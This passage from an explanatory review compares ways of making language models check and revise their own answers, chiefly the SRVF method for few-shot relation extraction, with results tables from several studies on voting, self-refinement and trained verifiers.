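Training the 4B model on its own verdicts also seems to have taught it little new, and mostly made it more likely to give right answers it could already find. After three rounds, its single answers were right 44.1% of the time, up from 31.0%, but the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

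### When the majority is wrong

Another substitute for an answer key is the model's most common answer. An earlier method, TTRL, samples many answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. This works surprisingly well even when that answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 18 and ten samples contain three 20s, one 18 and six other numbers, all different. The method wrongly rewards the three 20s and wrongly penalises the 18, but it rightly penalises the other six, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

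As training continues, more samples agree on 20, and the share of correct rewards falls towards zero. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. In one small model, the share of correct rewards across all questions fell from about 95% to 80%, while the majority answer's accuracy stayed at only about 70%.

A task with few labels has less protection against wrong rewards. The shop's model usually answers "delivery" for messages like the one about the double charge. Training on the majority answer would reward every "delivery" and penalise every "billing", so all the rewards for these messages would be wrong from the start.

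Pan and colleagues address this by training the same model as a verifier. The verifier reads solutions that lead to the majority answer, and training uses the question only if most of the verifier's verdicts are favourable. The verifier learns from the votes, with the majority answer as an example of a right answer and the least common answer as an example of a wrong one. The model also practises revising solutions it has rejected. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests and GPQA, before and after revision.

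| Model | Before training | Majority answers only | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.4% → 27.1% | 33.1% → 33.0% | 36.9% → 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.8% → 22.0% | 30.0% → 29.4% | 33.2% → 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% → 28.5% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 43.8% → 45.8% |

Training on majority answers raised first-answer accuracy considerably despite the trap, but it didn't make revision useful. CoVerRL raised accuracy further, and revision then added about two points. In the smallest model, the majority answers that passed the filter were right 88% of the time by the end, up from 75%.

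The filter still missed about half of the wrong answers. It can work because the majority is usually right, which gives the verifier mostly correct examples. On the shop's biased messages, the verifier would learn that "delivery" is correct, so it would probably approve the error. Having equal numbers of right and wrong examples was also important. In a related method without this balance, the verifier learned to reject nearly everything, and accuracy collapsed.

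### Whether models still need feedback

Huang and colleagues found that models prompted to revise their reasoning without outside help made it worse. Models trained with SCoRe are an exception, since they improve their own answers without outside help when answering. They still depend on feedback, but they received it during training, when their changes were checked against an answer key to see which had helped.

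CoVerRL weakens the case for an answer key, because its models learned to revise from votes alone. But it relied on questions whose answers a program could match and on a majority that was usually right. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that known answers, when available, are still considerably better for most models. The shop's labelled messages provide a few hundred known answers, far fewer than the thousands of problems in these studies.

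### Tasks without checkable answers

Some of what a model learns from mathematics carries over to other subjects. After S²R training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 61.1% to 90.8% on StrategyQA's yes/no questions and from 37.9% to 61.6% on a test of logic. As before, the base model's low starting scores exaggerate the effect. The instruction-tuned version scored 81.2% and 61.6%, so S²R had an advantage only on StrategyQA.

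Revision itself seems to transfer less well. With CoVerRL, revising added about three points on MATH but at most one on GPQA's science questions. Llama's accuracy at judging its own GPQA answers fell from 56.9% to 55.2%.

All of these tests have definite answers, including those on subjects the training did not cover. Qi and colleagues trained models on questions that included proofs and open scientific problems, which no program could mark. Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on MATH and 2.2 on Knights and Knaves, compared with almost ten when it trained on those puzzles. The researchers suspect the model couldn't tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones. None of the five studies tested revision on open-ended writing or on labels that depend on interpretation, such as what a customer is complaining about.

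### Models that already check while reasoning

Most leading models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they often check their work before answering. This doesn't necessarily make them good at revising. Chen and colleagues cite analyses that describe most of these checks as "fake verification" with little effect on the final answer, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' findings. In SCoRe's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning improved first answers, but revision still made them worse.

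A further round of revision therefore tends to add little. The Qwen3 model in Pan and colleagues' study reasoned at length before answering, and revision lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points after training on majority answers and raised it by 1.8 points after training with CoVerRL. The model is very small, but unguided revision also made little difference to larger reasoning models on RefineBench.

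All of these training methods change the answering model's parameters, which users of commercial models often can't do. These users can still train a small separate checker and put its feedback in the prompt, as Li, Miao and colleagues did for relation extraction.

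## A test case: few-shot relation extraction

Relation extraction means choosing, from a fixed list, the label that describes how two things in a sentence relate. For example, "William Shakespeare was born in England" links a person to a country of birth. People use relation extraction to build databases of facts from ordinary text. It resembles the shop's task because the label depends on interpreting a short passage.

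Li, Miao and colleagues used few-shot relation extraction to compare Self-Refine, self-consistency and GRACE with their own method, supervised rationale verification and feedback (SRVF). In SRVF, a small trained model checks the large model's explanation and, if it seems wrong, supplies new demonstrations for another attempt. SRVF gained several times as much as the other methods. They say self-consistency and GRACE gained little because neither gives the model explicit feedback.

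### Relation bias

A model can often guess a relation with little use of the sentence's context. The words "eggs" and "box" suggest that the box contains the eggs, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Li and colleagues use the term relation bias for errors a model makes by relying on such associations and neglecting the context. In their example, "data is derived from a study", the correct label is Entity-Origin because the data comes from the study. A model may choose Product-Producer instead because it associates data with a producer, but the producers are the investigators, whom the sentence doesn't mention.

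*Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that on some data, models do well when the prompt names the two entities and leaves out the sentence. Relying on the names alone fails when a sentence describes an unusual relation between familiar entities.

One of the three datasets that Li and colleagues used contains such cases by design. *SemEval-2010 Task 8* (Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes this set of sentences, which are labelled with nine relations or Other. The nine include groups of similar relations, and the table shows four of them. Agreement is the share of candidate sentences that two annotators labelled identically before discussing their differences.

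| Relation | Meaning | Example | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-Container | Something is inside a physical space | A bottle full of honey | 95.8% |
| Entity-Destination | Something is moving towards a place | The boy went to bed | 75.2% |
| Entity-Origin | Something comes from a place or material | Letters from foreign countries | 58.2% |
| Product-Producer | Someone or something makes a product | A factory manufactures suits | 84.8% |

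The label is Content-Container if apples "were already put in the basket" when someone arrived, but Entity-Destination if they "were quickly put in the basket". The nouns are the same, so a model has to distinguish a sentence that describes a state from one that describes a movement.

The low agreement on Entity-Origin suggests that relation bias doesn't explain every confusion. Hendrickx and colleagues had trouble defining both "entity" and "origin", so some errors may reflect an unclear boundary between labels.

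### Datasets and scoring

The other two datasets are TACRED and its corrected version, Re-TACRED. In TACRED, the first of the two things is always a person or an organisation, and the relations include employer, city of birth and cause of death. Crowdworkers chose each label from only the relations that fitted the recorded types of the two things, so if the data wrongly listed a law centre as a person, they couldn't choose the correct relation.

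In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had new workers relabel the whole TACRED dataset, with clearer definitions and regular checks on their accuracy. The new labels differed from the old ones for 23.9% of the sentences. A fine-tuned SpanBERT model scored 69.7 on TACRED and 85.3 on Re-TACRED, so many of its apparent errors came from the data.

| Dataset | Sentences | Labels | Share with none of the listed relations | Labelled examples in the 5-shot setting | Demonstrations in the first prompt |
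|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval | 10,717 | 10 | 17.4% | 50 | 10 |
| TACRED | 106,264 | 42 | 79.6% | 210 | 4 |
| Re-TACRED | 91,467 | 40 | 63.2% | 200 | 4 |

Here, "5-shot" means that Li and colleagues had five labelled sentences for each label, though the prompt had room for only some of them. If a program picks the demonstrations at random, the chance that at least one has the test sentence's correct label is 69% on SemEval and only 9% on TACRED. The labelled examples also don't show that about four in five TACRED sentences belong under "no relation", since that label has five examples like every other.

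The scores are micro-F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the relations reported by the model that are correct, and recall is the share of the real relations that it correctly identifies. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

"Micro" means the calculation pools the counts for all relations instead of averaging a separate score for each. Correctly answering "Other" or "no relation" earns no credit, but reporting a relation where none exists lowers precision.

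Suppose 200 of 1,000 sentences contain a relation, and a model reports 400 relations, of which 100 are correct. Its precision is 25%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 33.3%. A model that always answers "no relation" would have 80% accuracy on these sentences but an F1 of zero.

Revision can raise F1 without identifying any new relations. If revision changed 100 of the false reports to "no relation", precision would rise to 33.3% and F1 to 40. Li and colleagues report F1 but not recovery or harm rates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on TACRED came from such changes.

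Their SemEval scores are also not comparable with those from the original competition. The official score is an average of separate scores for each relation, and it requires the model to identify which of the two things is, for example, the product and which is the producer. The prompts in this study required only the name of the relation.

### Collecting good and bad explanations

SRVF needs examples of sound and faulty explanations to train its checker, which Li and colleagues call the rationale supervisor. The datasets contain labels but no explanations, so the language model has to write both kinds.

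To get a sound explanation, SRVF gives the model a sentence with its correct label and has the model explain why the label applies. In one example, a fuel truck stands in a large box in case diesel leaks, and the model explains that the truck is the content and the box is the container. SRVF then shows the model this explanation without the label and has the model choose from the full list of labels. It keeps the explanation only if the model chooses the correct one. The same explanations appear in the demonstrations.

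To get a faulty explanation, SRVF hides the correct label and shows the model a demonstration with a different one. For example, before labelling a sentence about moving something into a container, the model might see an example of Content-Container. If the model then gives a wrong answer, SRVF stores the answer and its explanation. Demonstrations with different labels can provoke different errors on the same sentence.

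Li and colleagues call these steps causal interventions because they control one influence on the answer and observe what the model does. They intervene by changing the prompt. Rewording the prompts made little difference to the final scores.

The method for collecting sound explanations depends on correct labels, since a wrong label leads the model to justify a mistake. GPT-4 rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5, and three people reviewed its ratings. With Llama-2-7B, the average rating was 4.15 on SemEval, 3.88 on Re-TACRED and 3.66 on TACRED. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score on TACRED mainly to labelling errors in the dataset.

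### Training the supervisor

The supervisor is a version of BERT, a language model much smaller than the one that answers. It turns each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers, and measures the similarity of two explanations by the dot product of their vectors. Training increases this similarity for some pairs of explanations and reduces it for others.

| Pair of explanations | Effect of training |
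|---|---|
| Both sound, for sentences with the same label | More similar |
| Both faulty, with the same correct label and the same wrong answer | More similar |
| One sound and one faulty, for the same sentence | Less similar |
| Both faulty, but from different kinds of confusion | Less similar |

From the second and fourth rows, the supervisor learns to distinguish kinds of error as well as correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, mistaking Entity-Destination for Content-Container is a different error from mistaking Component-Whole for Content-Container.

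Let S⁺ be the set of pairs that should be similar and S⁻ the set that should not. With sim for the similarity of a pair, training minimises the contrastive loss

```
             average of exp(sim / τ) over S⁺
L = −log  ─────────────────────────────────────
          sum of exp(sim / τ) over S⁺ and S⁻
```

The setting τ controls how strongly training concentrates on difficult pairs, such as a sound and a faulty explanation that look alike. Suppose τ is 0.2 and there are two pairs, one that should be similar and one that should not. If the first scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.2, the loss is about 0.05. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 3.05, and training adjusts the supervisor to correct them.

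### One sentence through the loop

Li and colleagues use the sentence "Please move the eggs into the box" to illustrate a common confusion. The correct label is Entity-Destination. The similarity scores, explanations and retrieved sentences below are invented.

The language model answers Content-Container and explains that the box holds the eggs. The supervisor compares this explanation with stored explanations that led to the same label. Some of these are sound and others are faulty. It then calculates

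bias score = highest similarity to a faulty explanation − highest similarity to a sound one.

If the closest faulty explanation has a similarity of 0.9 and the closest sound explanation has a similarity of 0.7, the bias score is 0.2. SRVF treats any score above zero as an error, so it rejects the answer.

SRVF then finds the faulty explanations most similar to the new one and looks up the sentences they came from. These might include "She poured the milk into the jug" and "He dropped the letter into the envelope", both of which the model had mislabelled as Content-Container. SRVF places these sentences in a new prompt with their correct labels and sound explanations, which point out the movement. It uses five such demonstrations on SemEval and four on the other datasets.

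The model receives the original sentence again and answers Entity-Destination. The supervisor compares the new explanation with stored explanations for that label. If the closest sound explanation has a similarity of 0.8 and the closest faulty one 0.4, the bias score is −0.4 and SRVF accepts the answer. If SRVF rejects the answer, it repeats the process, for up to five rounds.

The second prompt contains neither the old answer nor a statement that it was wrong, which avoids biasing the model toward a wrong draft. The prompt still contains information about the error, because SRVF retrieves only sentences for which the rejected label was a mistake. None of the new demonstrations can therefore have that label. The model sees no example of Content-Container and probably several of Entity-Destination.

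This also makes false alarms risky. If the supervisor rejects a correct Content-Container answer to "There are five eggs in the box", every new demonstration points to some other label.

### Results with Llama-2-7B

Li and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the first demonstrations. The first picked them at random. The second used SimCSE, a ready-made model that finds sentences with similar meanings. The third used a task-specific retriever, a BERT model trained on the labelled examples to find sentences with similar relations.

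The table shows average F1 without correction and how many points each method added or subtracted. The averages cover the three datasets with 5, 10, 20 and 50 examples per label.

| First demonstrations | No correction | Self-Refine | Self-consistency | GRACE | SRVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.60 | −0.55 | +0.80 | +2.31 | +10.65 |
| SimCSE | 43.36 | −0.51 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +6.49 |
| Task-specific | 48.41 | −0.50 | +0.50 | +0.24 | +3.24 |

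SRVF had the highest score in all 36 combinations of dataset, number of examples and retrieval method. However, choosing better demonstrations helped more than correcting the answers afterwards. Switching from random to task-specific demonstrations raised F1 by 16.8 points without any revision, while adding SRVF to random demonstrations raised it by 10.7.

The gain with random demonstrations is so large because SRVF's supervisor learns from all the labelled examples, while the prompt contains only ten, however many are available. On SemEval, increasing the examples from five to 50 per label barely changed the uncorrected score (48.4 to 49.3) but raised SRVF's gain from 6.5 to 22.0 points. With the task-specific retriever, which also learned from all the examples, the gain stayed between 2.1 and 3.4 points.

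The task-specific row is the fairest of the three by Kamoi and colleagues' information test, since the first answer and the revision both draw on a small model trained with the same labels. The supervisor still has the model's first explanation, which the retriever couldn't have used. A reasonable estimate is therefore that SRVF adds about three points, rather than ten, to a well-designed first prompt.

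SRVF also reduced the confusion in the egg example. Across all the SemEval runs, Llama-2-7B labelled Entity-Destination sentences as Content-Container 687 times before correction and 437 times after it. This supports the claim that SRVF reduces relation bias, although nearly two thirds of these errors remained.

Two of the scores behind the averages are probably wrong. On TACRED with 50 examples per label, self-consistency scores 25.42 with both random and SimCSE demonstrations, and GRACE scores 26.46 with both. Such exact matches are very unlikely, and both scores are below the 27.81 that SimCSE demonstrations give without correction. The repeated figures also appear in the camera-ready version that Li and colleagues posted online. Without this setting, the average gains with SimCSE would be 0.76 points for self-consistency and 0.66 for GRACE, still far below SRVF's.

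### Other models and longer texts

Li and colleagues also tested SRVF on larger and newer models, using task-specific demonstrations and five or ten examples per label.

| Model | No correction | SRVF | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.05 | 47.47 | 3.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 46.97 | 48.20 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.58 | 53.26 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 54.47 | 56.94 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.69 | 51.60 | 2.9 |

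The gains don't shrink steadily as models improve, but even the strongest of these models is old. The results don't show whether a current reasoning model would still confuse eggs being moved into a box with eggs already inside one.

The other methods were missing from this comparison. A reviewer for the AAAI conference, which accepted the paper, asked for results from a stronger model, so Li and colleagues ran every method on Llama-3-70B. They had time to test only on SemEval with five examples per label.

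| First demonstrations | No correction | Self-Refine | Self-consistency | GRACE | SRVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.36 | −0.04 | +0.90 | +1.38 | +6.65 |
| SimCSE | 69.40 | +0.19 | +0.48 | +0.94 | +4.47 |
| Task-specific | 71.21 | +0.13 | +0.46 | +1.14 | +3.47 |

The ranking of the methods is almost the same as with Llama-2-7B. Self-Refine no longer lowers the score noticeably, but it doesn't raise it much either. With task-specific demonstrations, GRACE now gains about a third as much as SRVF, so its poor result with the smaller model may not be typical.

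Another reviewer asked about smaller models. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, SRVF raised average F1 by 1.3 points on SemEval, 3.8 on TACRED and 13.7 on Re-TACRED. With Qwen2.5-3B, the gains were 4.9, 7.3 and 11.5 points. These averages include results with random demonstrations, which leave more room for improvement.

SRVF also improved relation extraction from whole documents, where the model must first decide which pairs of entities might be related and then choose among 96 relations. It raised Llama-3-8B's average F1 from 7.9 to 16.1 with randomly chosen demonstrations, from 14.1 to 18.8 with demonstrations chosen by SimCSE, and from 18.2 to 20.8 with demonstrations chosen by a task-specific method. These scores are still too low for most practical purposes.

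A small fine-tuned model can be a better choice than either approach. On the three sentence datasets, KnowPrompt, a method for fine-tuning on few examples, averaged 45.7, which is between Llama-2-7B's averages without correction (44.1) and with SRVF (47.5). On Re-TACRED alone, KnowPrompt averaged 52.7 and Llama-2-7B with SRVF averaged 47.1. Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when thousands of labelled sentences are available. SpanBERT scored 69.7 on TACRED after training on the full dataset, nearly twice what Llama-3-70B with SRVF scored there in the 5-shot and 10-shot settings.

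### Cost and number of rounds

SRVF adds fairly little running time because it generates another answer only when the supervisor rejects the first. On SemEval with a 7B model, Li and colleagues measured an increase from 0.31 to 0.40 seconds per sentence, or about 29%. Voting among five answers requires generating all five for every sentence. Self-Refine also took longer than SRVF, even counting the time spent collecting explanations and training SRVF's supervisor.

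The preparation is still a drawback for anyone who labels only a few sentences, because it includes generating sound explanations, provoking errors and training the small model. This work is done once and serves every later use.

The first round of correction brought the largest improvement, up to 11 points in F1. Scores kept rising through the third round and levelled off after about four rounds. Li and colleagues ran Self-Refine for only one round because further rounds lowered its score.

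On SemEval, performance usually improved as the number of new demonstrations rose from one to three, but declined beyond seven. Li and colleagues suggest that some of the extra examples were misleading.

### How much the new demonstrations add

If explicit feedback explains SRVF's advantage, most of the gain should disappear when the model doesn't receive the new demonstrations. Li and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the method one at a time. The table gives average F1 for Llama-2-7B over all three ways of choosing the first demonstrations, with five or ten examples per label. The scores for the other methods are averages of the published results for the same settings.

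| Method | Average F1 | Change from no correction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.0 | – |
| Self-Refine | 38.5 | −0.6 |
| GRACE | 39.7 | +0.7 |
| Self-consistency | 39.8 | +0.8 |
| SRVF, using the closest retrieved example's label as the answer | 40.8 | +1.8 |
| SRVF with the original demonstrations | 41.9 | +2.9 |
| Full SRVF | 44.3 | +5.3 |

With the original demonstrations, the model receives no message about its error. It answers the same prompt again, and the supervisor decides whether to accept the new answer. This filtering accounts for 54% of SRVF's gain. Stechly and colleagues tested the same kind of filtering on puzzles, using a reliable program instead of a trained checker.

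Across datasets, filtering with the original demonstrations added 2.2 to 3.6 points in each of the six settings, and the new demonstrations added another 1.9 to 3.4. Explicit feedback therefore seems useful, but it explains only about half of the improvement.

The result also weakens the argument that reusing the original demonstrations would make the model repeat its first answer. That must happen for some sentences, but the model improved enough of its other answers to raise its score by 2.9 points.

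Even the half that depends on new demonstrations may not come entirely from feedback about the error. Relevant demonstrations can improve an answer simply because the first ones were poor, especially if those were chosen at random. Li and colleagues published only the combined average for this test, which doesn't show how much new demonstrations add when the first ones were already well chosen.

The version without a second answer copies the label of the closest retrieved example instead of asking the language model again. It scored 3.6 points lower than full SRVF. The two should have scored about the same if SRVF worked only because the supervisor could classify relations by itself, so the language model contributes something when it rereads the sentence with the new examples.

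### Why the supervisor was a better filter

GRACE also uses a trained model to choose among up to five answers, but it gained only 0.7 points, compared with 2.9 for SRVF's filter. Neither method gives the language model explicit feedback in this comparison, so the difference must have another cause, most likely how the two checkers were trained.

GRACE learns to compare steps in a solution, but an explanation for a relation usually has only one step. Li and colleagues therefore used GRACE's discriminator to choose among complete explanations, so GRACE lost the advantage of correcting a solution while the model is still writing it. SRVF's supervisor learned from errors that the researchers deliberately provoked on this task.

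Other tests point to the importance of this training data:

| Change to SRVF | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 44.3 |
| Ordinary classification training instead of the contrastive loss | 43.9 |
| Random demonstrations when provoking errors | 42.4 |
| No correct labels when collecting sound explanations | 36.8 |

The contrastive loss adds only about half a point, while the way SRVF collects its explanations matters much more. If it collects them without the correct labels, the score falls below the 39.0 the model achieves with no correction. The explanations also appear in the demonstrations, so bad ones may harm the answers as well as the supervisor.

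A badly trained supervisor can also make correction harmful. With task-specific demonstrations, Llama-2-7B averaged 44.1 without correction and 47.5 with SRVF at the standard τ of 0.2. With τ at 0.05, the individual scores averaged 35.2. At 0.5 they averaged 48.4, so the main results don't depend on picking the most favourable value.

These findings favour Li and colleagues' explanation that existing methods look for the wrong kind of error over their other explanation, that voting and GRACE provide no explicit feedback. The first, about the feedback objective, explains why a checker trained on relation errors helps even when the model is never told what was wrong.

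### Whether the other methods had a fair chance

Self-Refine provides explicit feedback, but the version in this experiment had little chance of detecting relation bias because Li and colleagues instructed its checker to look for inconsistencies between the explanation and the label. In their example, Musk is the founder of Space X in the explanation but an employee or senior member in the label.

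An answer affected by relation bias usually passes this check, as the shop's "delivery" would, because its explanation fits the wrong label. For the eggs and the box, asking whether the sentence describes a movement or a state might have worked better. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well self-criticism could work when the model is prompted to look for the right kind of error.

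The revision prompt included the original demonstrations and a warning to avoid the reported mistake. Li and colleagues criticise existing methods for lacking demonstrations, but that criticism doesn't apply to this version of Self-Refine.

The methods also differed in temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied as it increases. The paper reports a temperature of 1 for SRVF and 0.7 for the other methods, but it gives these settings in its description of GPT-3.5, so it isn't clear whether they also applied to the Llama models. More variation could help SRVF find a different answer after a rejection, or help a vote by making its errors less alike. Running every method at both temperatures would have shown whether the difference affected the results.

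One reviewer complained that the paper gave little detail on how the other methods worked in this task, including what counted as a majority vote. Li and colleagues pointed to the supplementary material, which describes a simple vote among five predictions. That is a reasonable version of self-consistency, and its small gains fit the idea that a model with relation bias repeats the same mistake in most of its answers.

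The supervisor's training gives SRVF another advantage over voting and Self-Refine, which use the labels only in the prompt's demonstrations. GRACE is the closest comparison here because it also has a trained discriminator. The experiment would be more informative if it included a vote weighted by SRVF's supervisor, because that vote would use the same labels and checker without sending feedback to the language model.

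A direct test of explicit feedback would keep the supervisor fixed and change only the message to the model. SRVF already has the correct label for each retrieved sentence and the wrong label the model gave it, so the message could include a warning that the model may be confusing Entity-Destination with Content-Container. This warning could replace the new demonstrations or accompany them.

*LC-ICL* (2026) gives some reason to try this. It adds a model's past errors, labeled by type, to the demonstrations as negative examples. For relation extraction, these labels generally helped more than summaries of what had gone wrong. Short explanations worked better when the task had a single relation and the model kept making similar errors. But the errors come from other sentences and appear before the model's first answer, so the result doesn't show whether naming the confusion would help a model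 revise.

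## Evidence from other labelling and extraction tasks

Relation extraction is one of many tasks in which a model picks from a fixed set of labels and has little to check its answer against. The studies below test related ideas one at a time, rather than combining a trained checker with new demonstrations as SRVF does. Their tasks range from sorting reviews to finding battery sizes in car advertisements.

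### Past mistakes as demonstrations

SRVF's new demonstrations come from sentences that the model once mislabelled, but the prompt doesn't mention the mistakes. In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) included the model's mistakes in the prompt. They tested four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on 17 text-classification datasets, covering subjects such as sentiment, news topics and hate speech.

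The model first labels a text using eight random demonstrations. It then labels each demonstration in turn, using the other seven as examples. A second prompt lists every demonstration with its predicted and correct labels, then gives the original text with its predicted label and asks the model to fill in the correct one. In the shop's version, one entry might read, "The courier was quick, but the invoice is wrong. Predicted label: delivery. Correct label: billing."

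The researchers varied how many of the eight demonstrations the model had mislabelled, and compared the corrective prompt with an ordinary one that used the same demonstrations. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's scores with the ordinary prompt and then the corrective one.

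| Test | Labels | No demonstrations mislabelled | Half | Three quarters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 2 | 91.6 → 91.6 | 90.2 → 86.3 | 85.2 → 40.5 | 86.0 → 12.9 |
| CR, product reviews | 2 | 93.2 → 93.2 | 93.5 → 83.6 | 91.1 → 55.7 | 91.1 → 8.0 |
| AG News, news topics | 4 | 87.3 → 87.3 | 84.1 → 83.0 | 68.7 → 56.0 | 83.6 → 13.5 |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia topics | 14 | 85.6 → 85.6 | 80.5 → 84.6 | 81.6 → 86.6 | 78.8 → 12.8 |

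Across all models and datasets, the two prompts did equally well when the demonstrations contained no mistakes. The corrective prompt was significantly worse once a quarter of the demonstrations contained mistakes.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think that the corrections confuse the model about the task. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, that the model learned to change every label. When all eight demonstrations contain a mistake, the correct label always differs from the predicted one. On SST-2, reversing every answer would turn a score of 86 into about 14, and the corrective prompt scored 12.9. On CR, reversing every answer would give about 9, and the corrective prompt scored 8.0.

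AG News has four labels, so a changed answer can still be wrong. Only about 16% of Llama's first answers were wrong, yet its F1 score was 13.5 after it apparently changed nearly all its answers. To reach even that score, it must have found the right label for most of its errors. Although these estimates are rough because F1 is not the same as accuracy, they suggest that Llama could often produce the right alternative but couldn't identify which answers needed it.

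The corrections describe mistakes on other texts, so they do not show whether the current answer is wrong. They mainly seem to affect how often the model changes its answer, much as demonstrations did in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In normal use, a model with 90% accuracy would mislabel fewer than one in eight demonstrations on average, so the corrective prompt would mostly encourage it to copy its first answer. SRVF's supervisor, by contrast, checks the current answer before supplying any new examples.

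In ordinary prompts, demonstrations that the model had mislabelled worked no better than others, and Llama's score on SST-2 fell from 91.6 to 86.0 when all eight were of this kind. SRVF's examples therefore probably help because they resemble the current error, not simply because the model once got them wrong.

The experiment used only labels, without instructions or explanations of the mistakes. A better prompt might have worked, although preliminary tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results.

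### Voting and self-criticism in expert annotation

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could replace specialists who label documents in finance, law and biomedicine. One task was to decide whether a sentence about monetary policy points to tightening, easing or neither. The researchers took 200 items from each of five datasets and gave the models the annotation guidelines but no demonstrations. The table shows average accuracy.

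| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Self-Refine | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 67.4% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7% | 67.3% | 68.4% | 68.9% |

Compared with direct answers, voting gained seven correct answers out of 1,000 for GPT-4o and two for Gemini. The votes came from step-by-step answers, which were slightly less accurate than direct ones, so voting added 1.1 and 1.6 points over a single step-by-step answer. Self-Refine lowered both models' averages. Results were similar for relation extraction, where voting added less than a point and Self-Refine subtracted about half a point.

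Changing the model made a larger difference. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 72.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking 72.9%, although few of the differences on individual datasets were statistically significant. On one legal dataset, where models had to identify the function of a passage in a court decision, no model scored above 47.5% with any method. Tseng and colleagues suspect that models misunderstand the specialised guidelines, in which case a model reviewing its own answer would repeat the misunderstanding.

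Debate among three different models worked better. They debated only the items they had first labelled differently, for up to two rounds. Debate consistently beat a vote on the first labels, but fell short of choosing the correct label whenever at least one model had initially given it. Claude rarely changed its label, even when another model had the right one. GPT-4o and Gemini changed theirs more often, but not reliably to the correct label.

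### Fixed options and free answers

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* compares revision on the same questions with and without answer options. In one test, models identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The other contains questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Six models, from a 1.7-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.0 Flash, reviewed their answers up to five times without outside feedback. The table shows their average accuracy with the plain prompt, calculated from the published scores.

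| Test | Format | First answer | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Multiple choice | 36.5% | 35.3% | 38.2% |
| Pronouns | Free answer | 21.3% | 22.2% | 21.7% |
| Misconceptions | Multiple choice | 57.5% | 59.5% | 61.9% |
| Misconceptions | Free answer | 73.3% | 71.6% | 72.6% |

Accuracy rose more in the multiple-choice format than in the free format, even though models rarely changed their multiple-choice answers, because the few changes included more corrections than new errors. Changes were common in the free format, but corrections and new errors largely offset each other.

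One of the misconception questions asks which church all Mexicans belong to. Llama-3.1-8B first chose a wrong option, then switched to another wrong one, which said that 95% of Mexicans are Catholic, and kept that answer for several rounds. In the fifth round, it chose the correct option, that there is no such church.

Llama's multiple-choice score on this test rose from 52.6% to 64.2%, the largest gain of the six. Qwen2.5-14B gained only one point, and Gemini had no net change. When models were prompted to reason step by step, average multiple-choice accuracy on pronouns fell by 1.4 points over five rounds. Judging by the scores, the tests had only about 120 and 95 questions. Stav and colleagues also had mixed results, with significant multiple-choice gains for two of five models. Revision lowered accuracy on BoolQ's yes/no questions for most of the models Zhang tested.

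The paper also doesn't compare the five reviews with a vote among six fresh answers, so it's unclear whether the reviews were a good use of computation.

### A reviewer for table columns

Databases often contain tables without headers, so anyone searching them must work out what each column holds. A column with entries such as "PT30M" might need the label Duration. *Evaluating Knowledge Generation and Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Column Type Annotation* (Korini and Bizer, 2025) tested four models on this task, using three collections of tables with 26 to 66 possible labels.

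After the model's first answer, a second prompt told it to review the labels as if another model had produced them, explain why each was right or wrong, and replace the wrong ones. With no further information provided, this review lowered the score in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average score fell by 1.2 points, mostly because Llama-3.1-8B dropped ten points on one small dataset. A vote among three answers raised F1 by an average of 1.1 points.

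Korini and Bizer also gave the reviewer tips for telling similar labels apart, which GPT-4o wrote based on mistakes in a labelled validation set. For example, reviews contain opinions and words such as "recommend", while recipe descriptions contain words such as "preheat". The reviewer saw only the tips for the labels chosen in the first answer. For comparison, another version put all the tips in the first prompt and had no reviewer. The table shows GPT-4o's results. The scores are micro-F1, except for WikiTURL's, which give partial credit because its columns can have several labels.

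| Dataset | First answer | Reviewed without tips | All tips in the first prompt | Reviewed with selected tips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTAB V2 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| Limaye | 82.6 | 82.9 | 85.0 | 84.9 |
| WikiTURL | 63.2 | 63.0 | 68.7 | 63.2 |

On SOTAB V2, reviewing the first answer with tips raised the score by 6.2 points. The final score was 3.4 points higher than when the tips were in the first prompt, perhaps because the relevant tips can be selected once there is a first answer, while the first prompt has to include all of them. The shop could do the same by showing its model advice about "delivery" only after the model has chosen that label.

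But the advantage didn't extend to the other datasets. Including the tips in the first prompt instead worked equally well on Limaye and much better on WikiTURL. When Llama-3.1-8B reviewed its first answers with the tips, its scores fell on all three datasets, so a weak model may not benefit from this kind of feedback.

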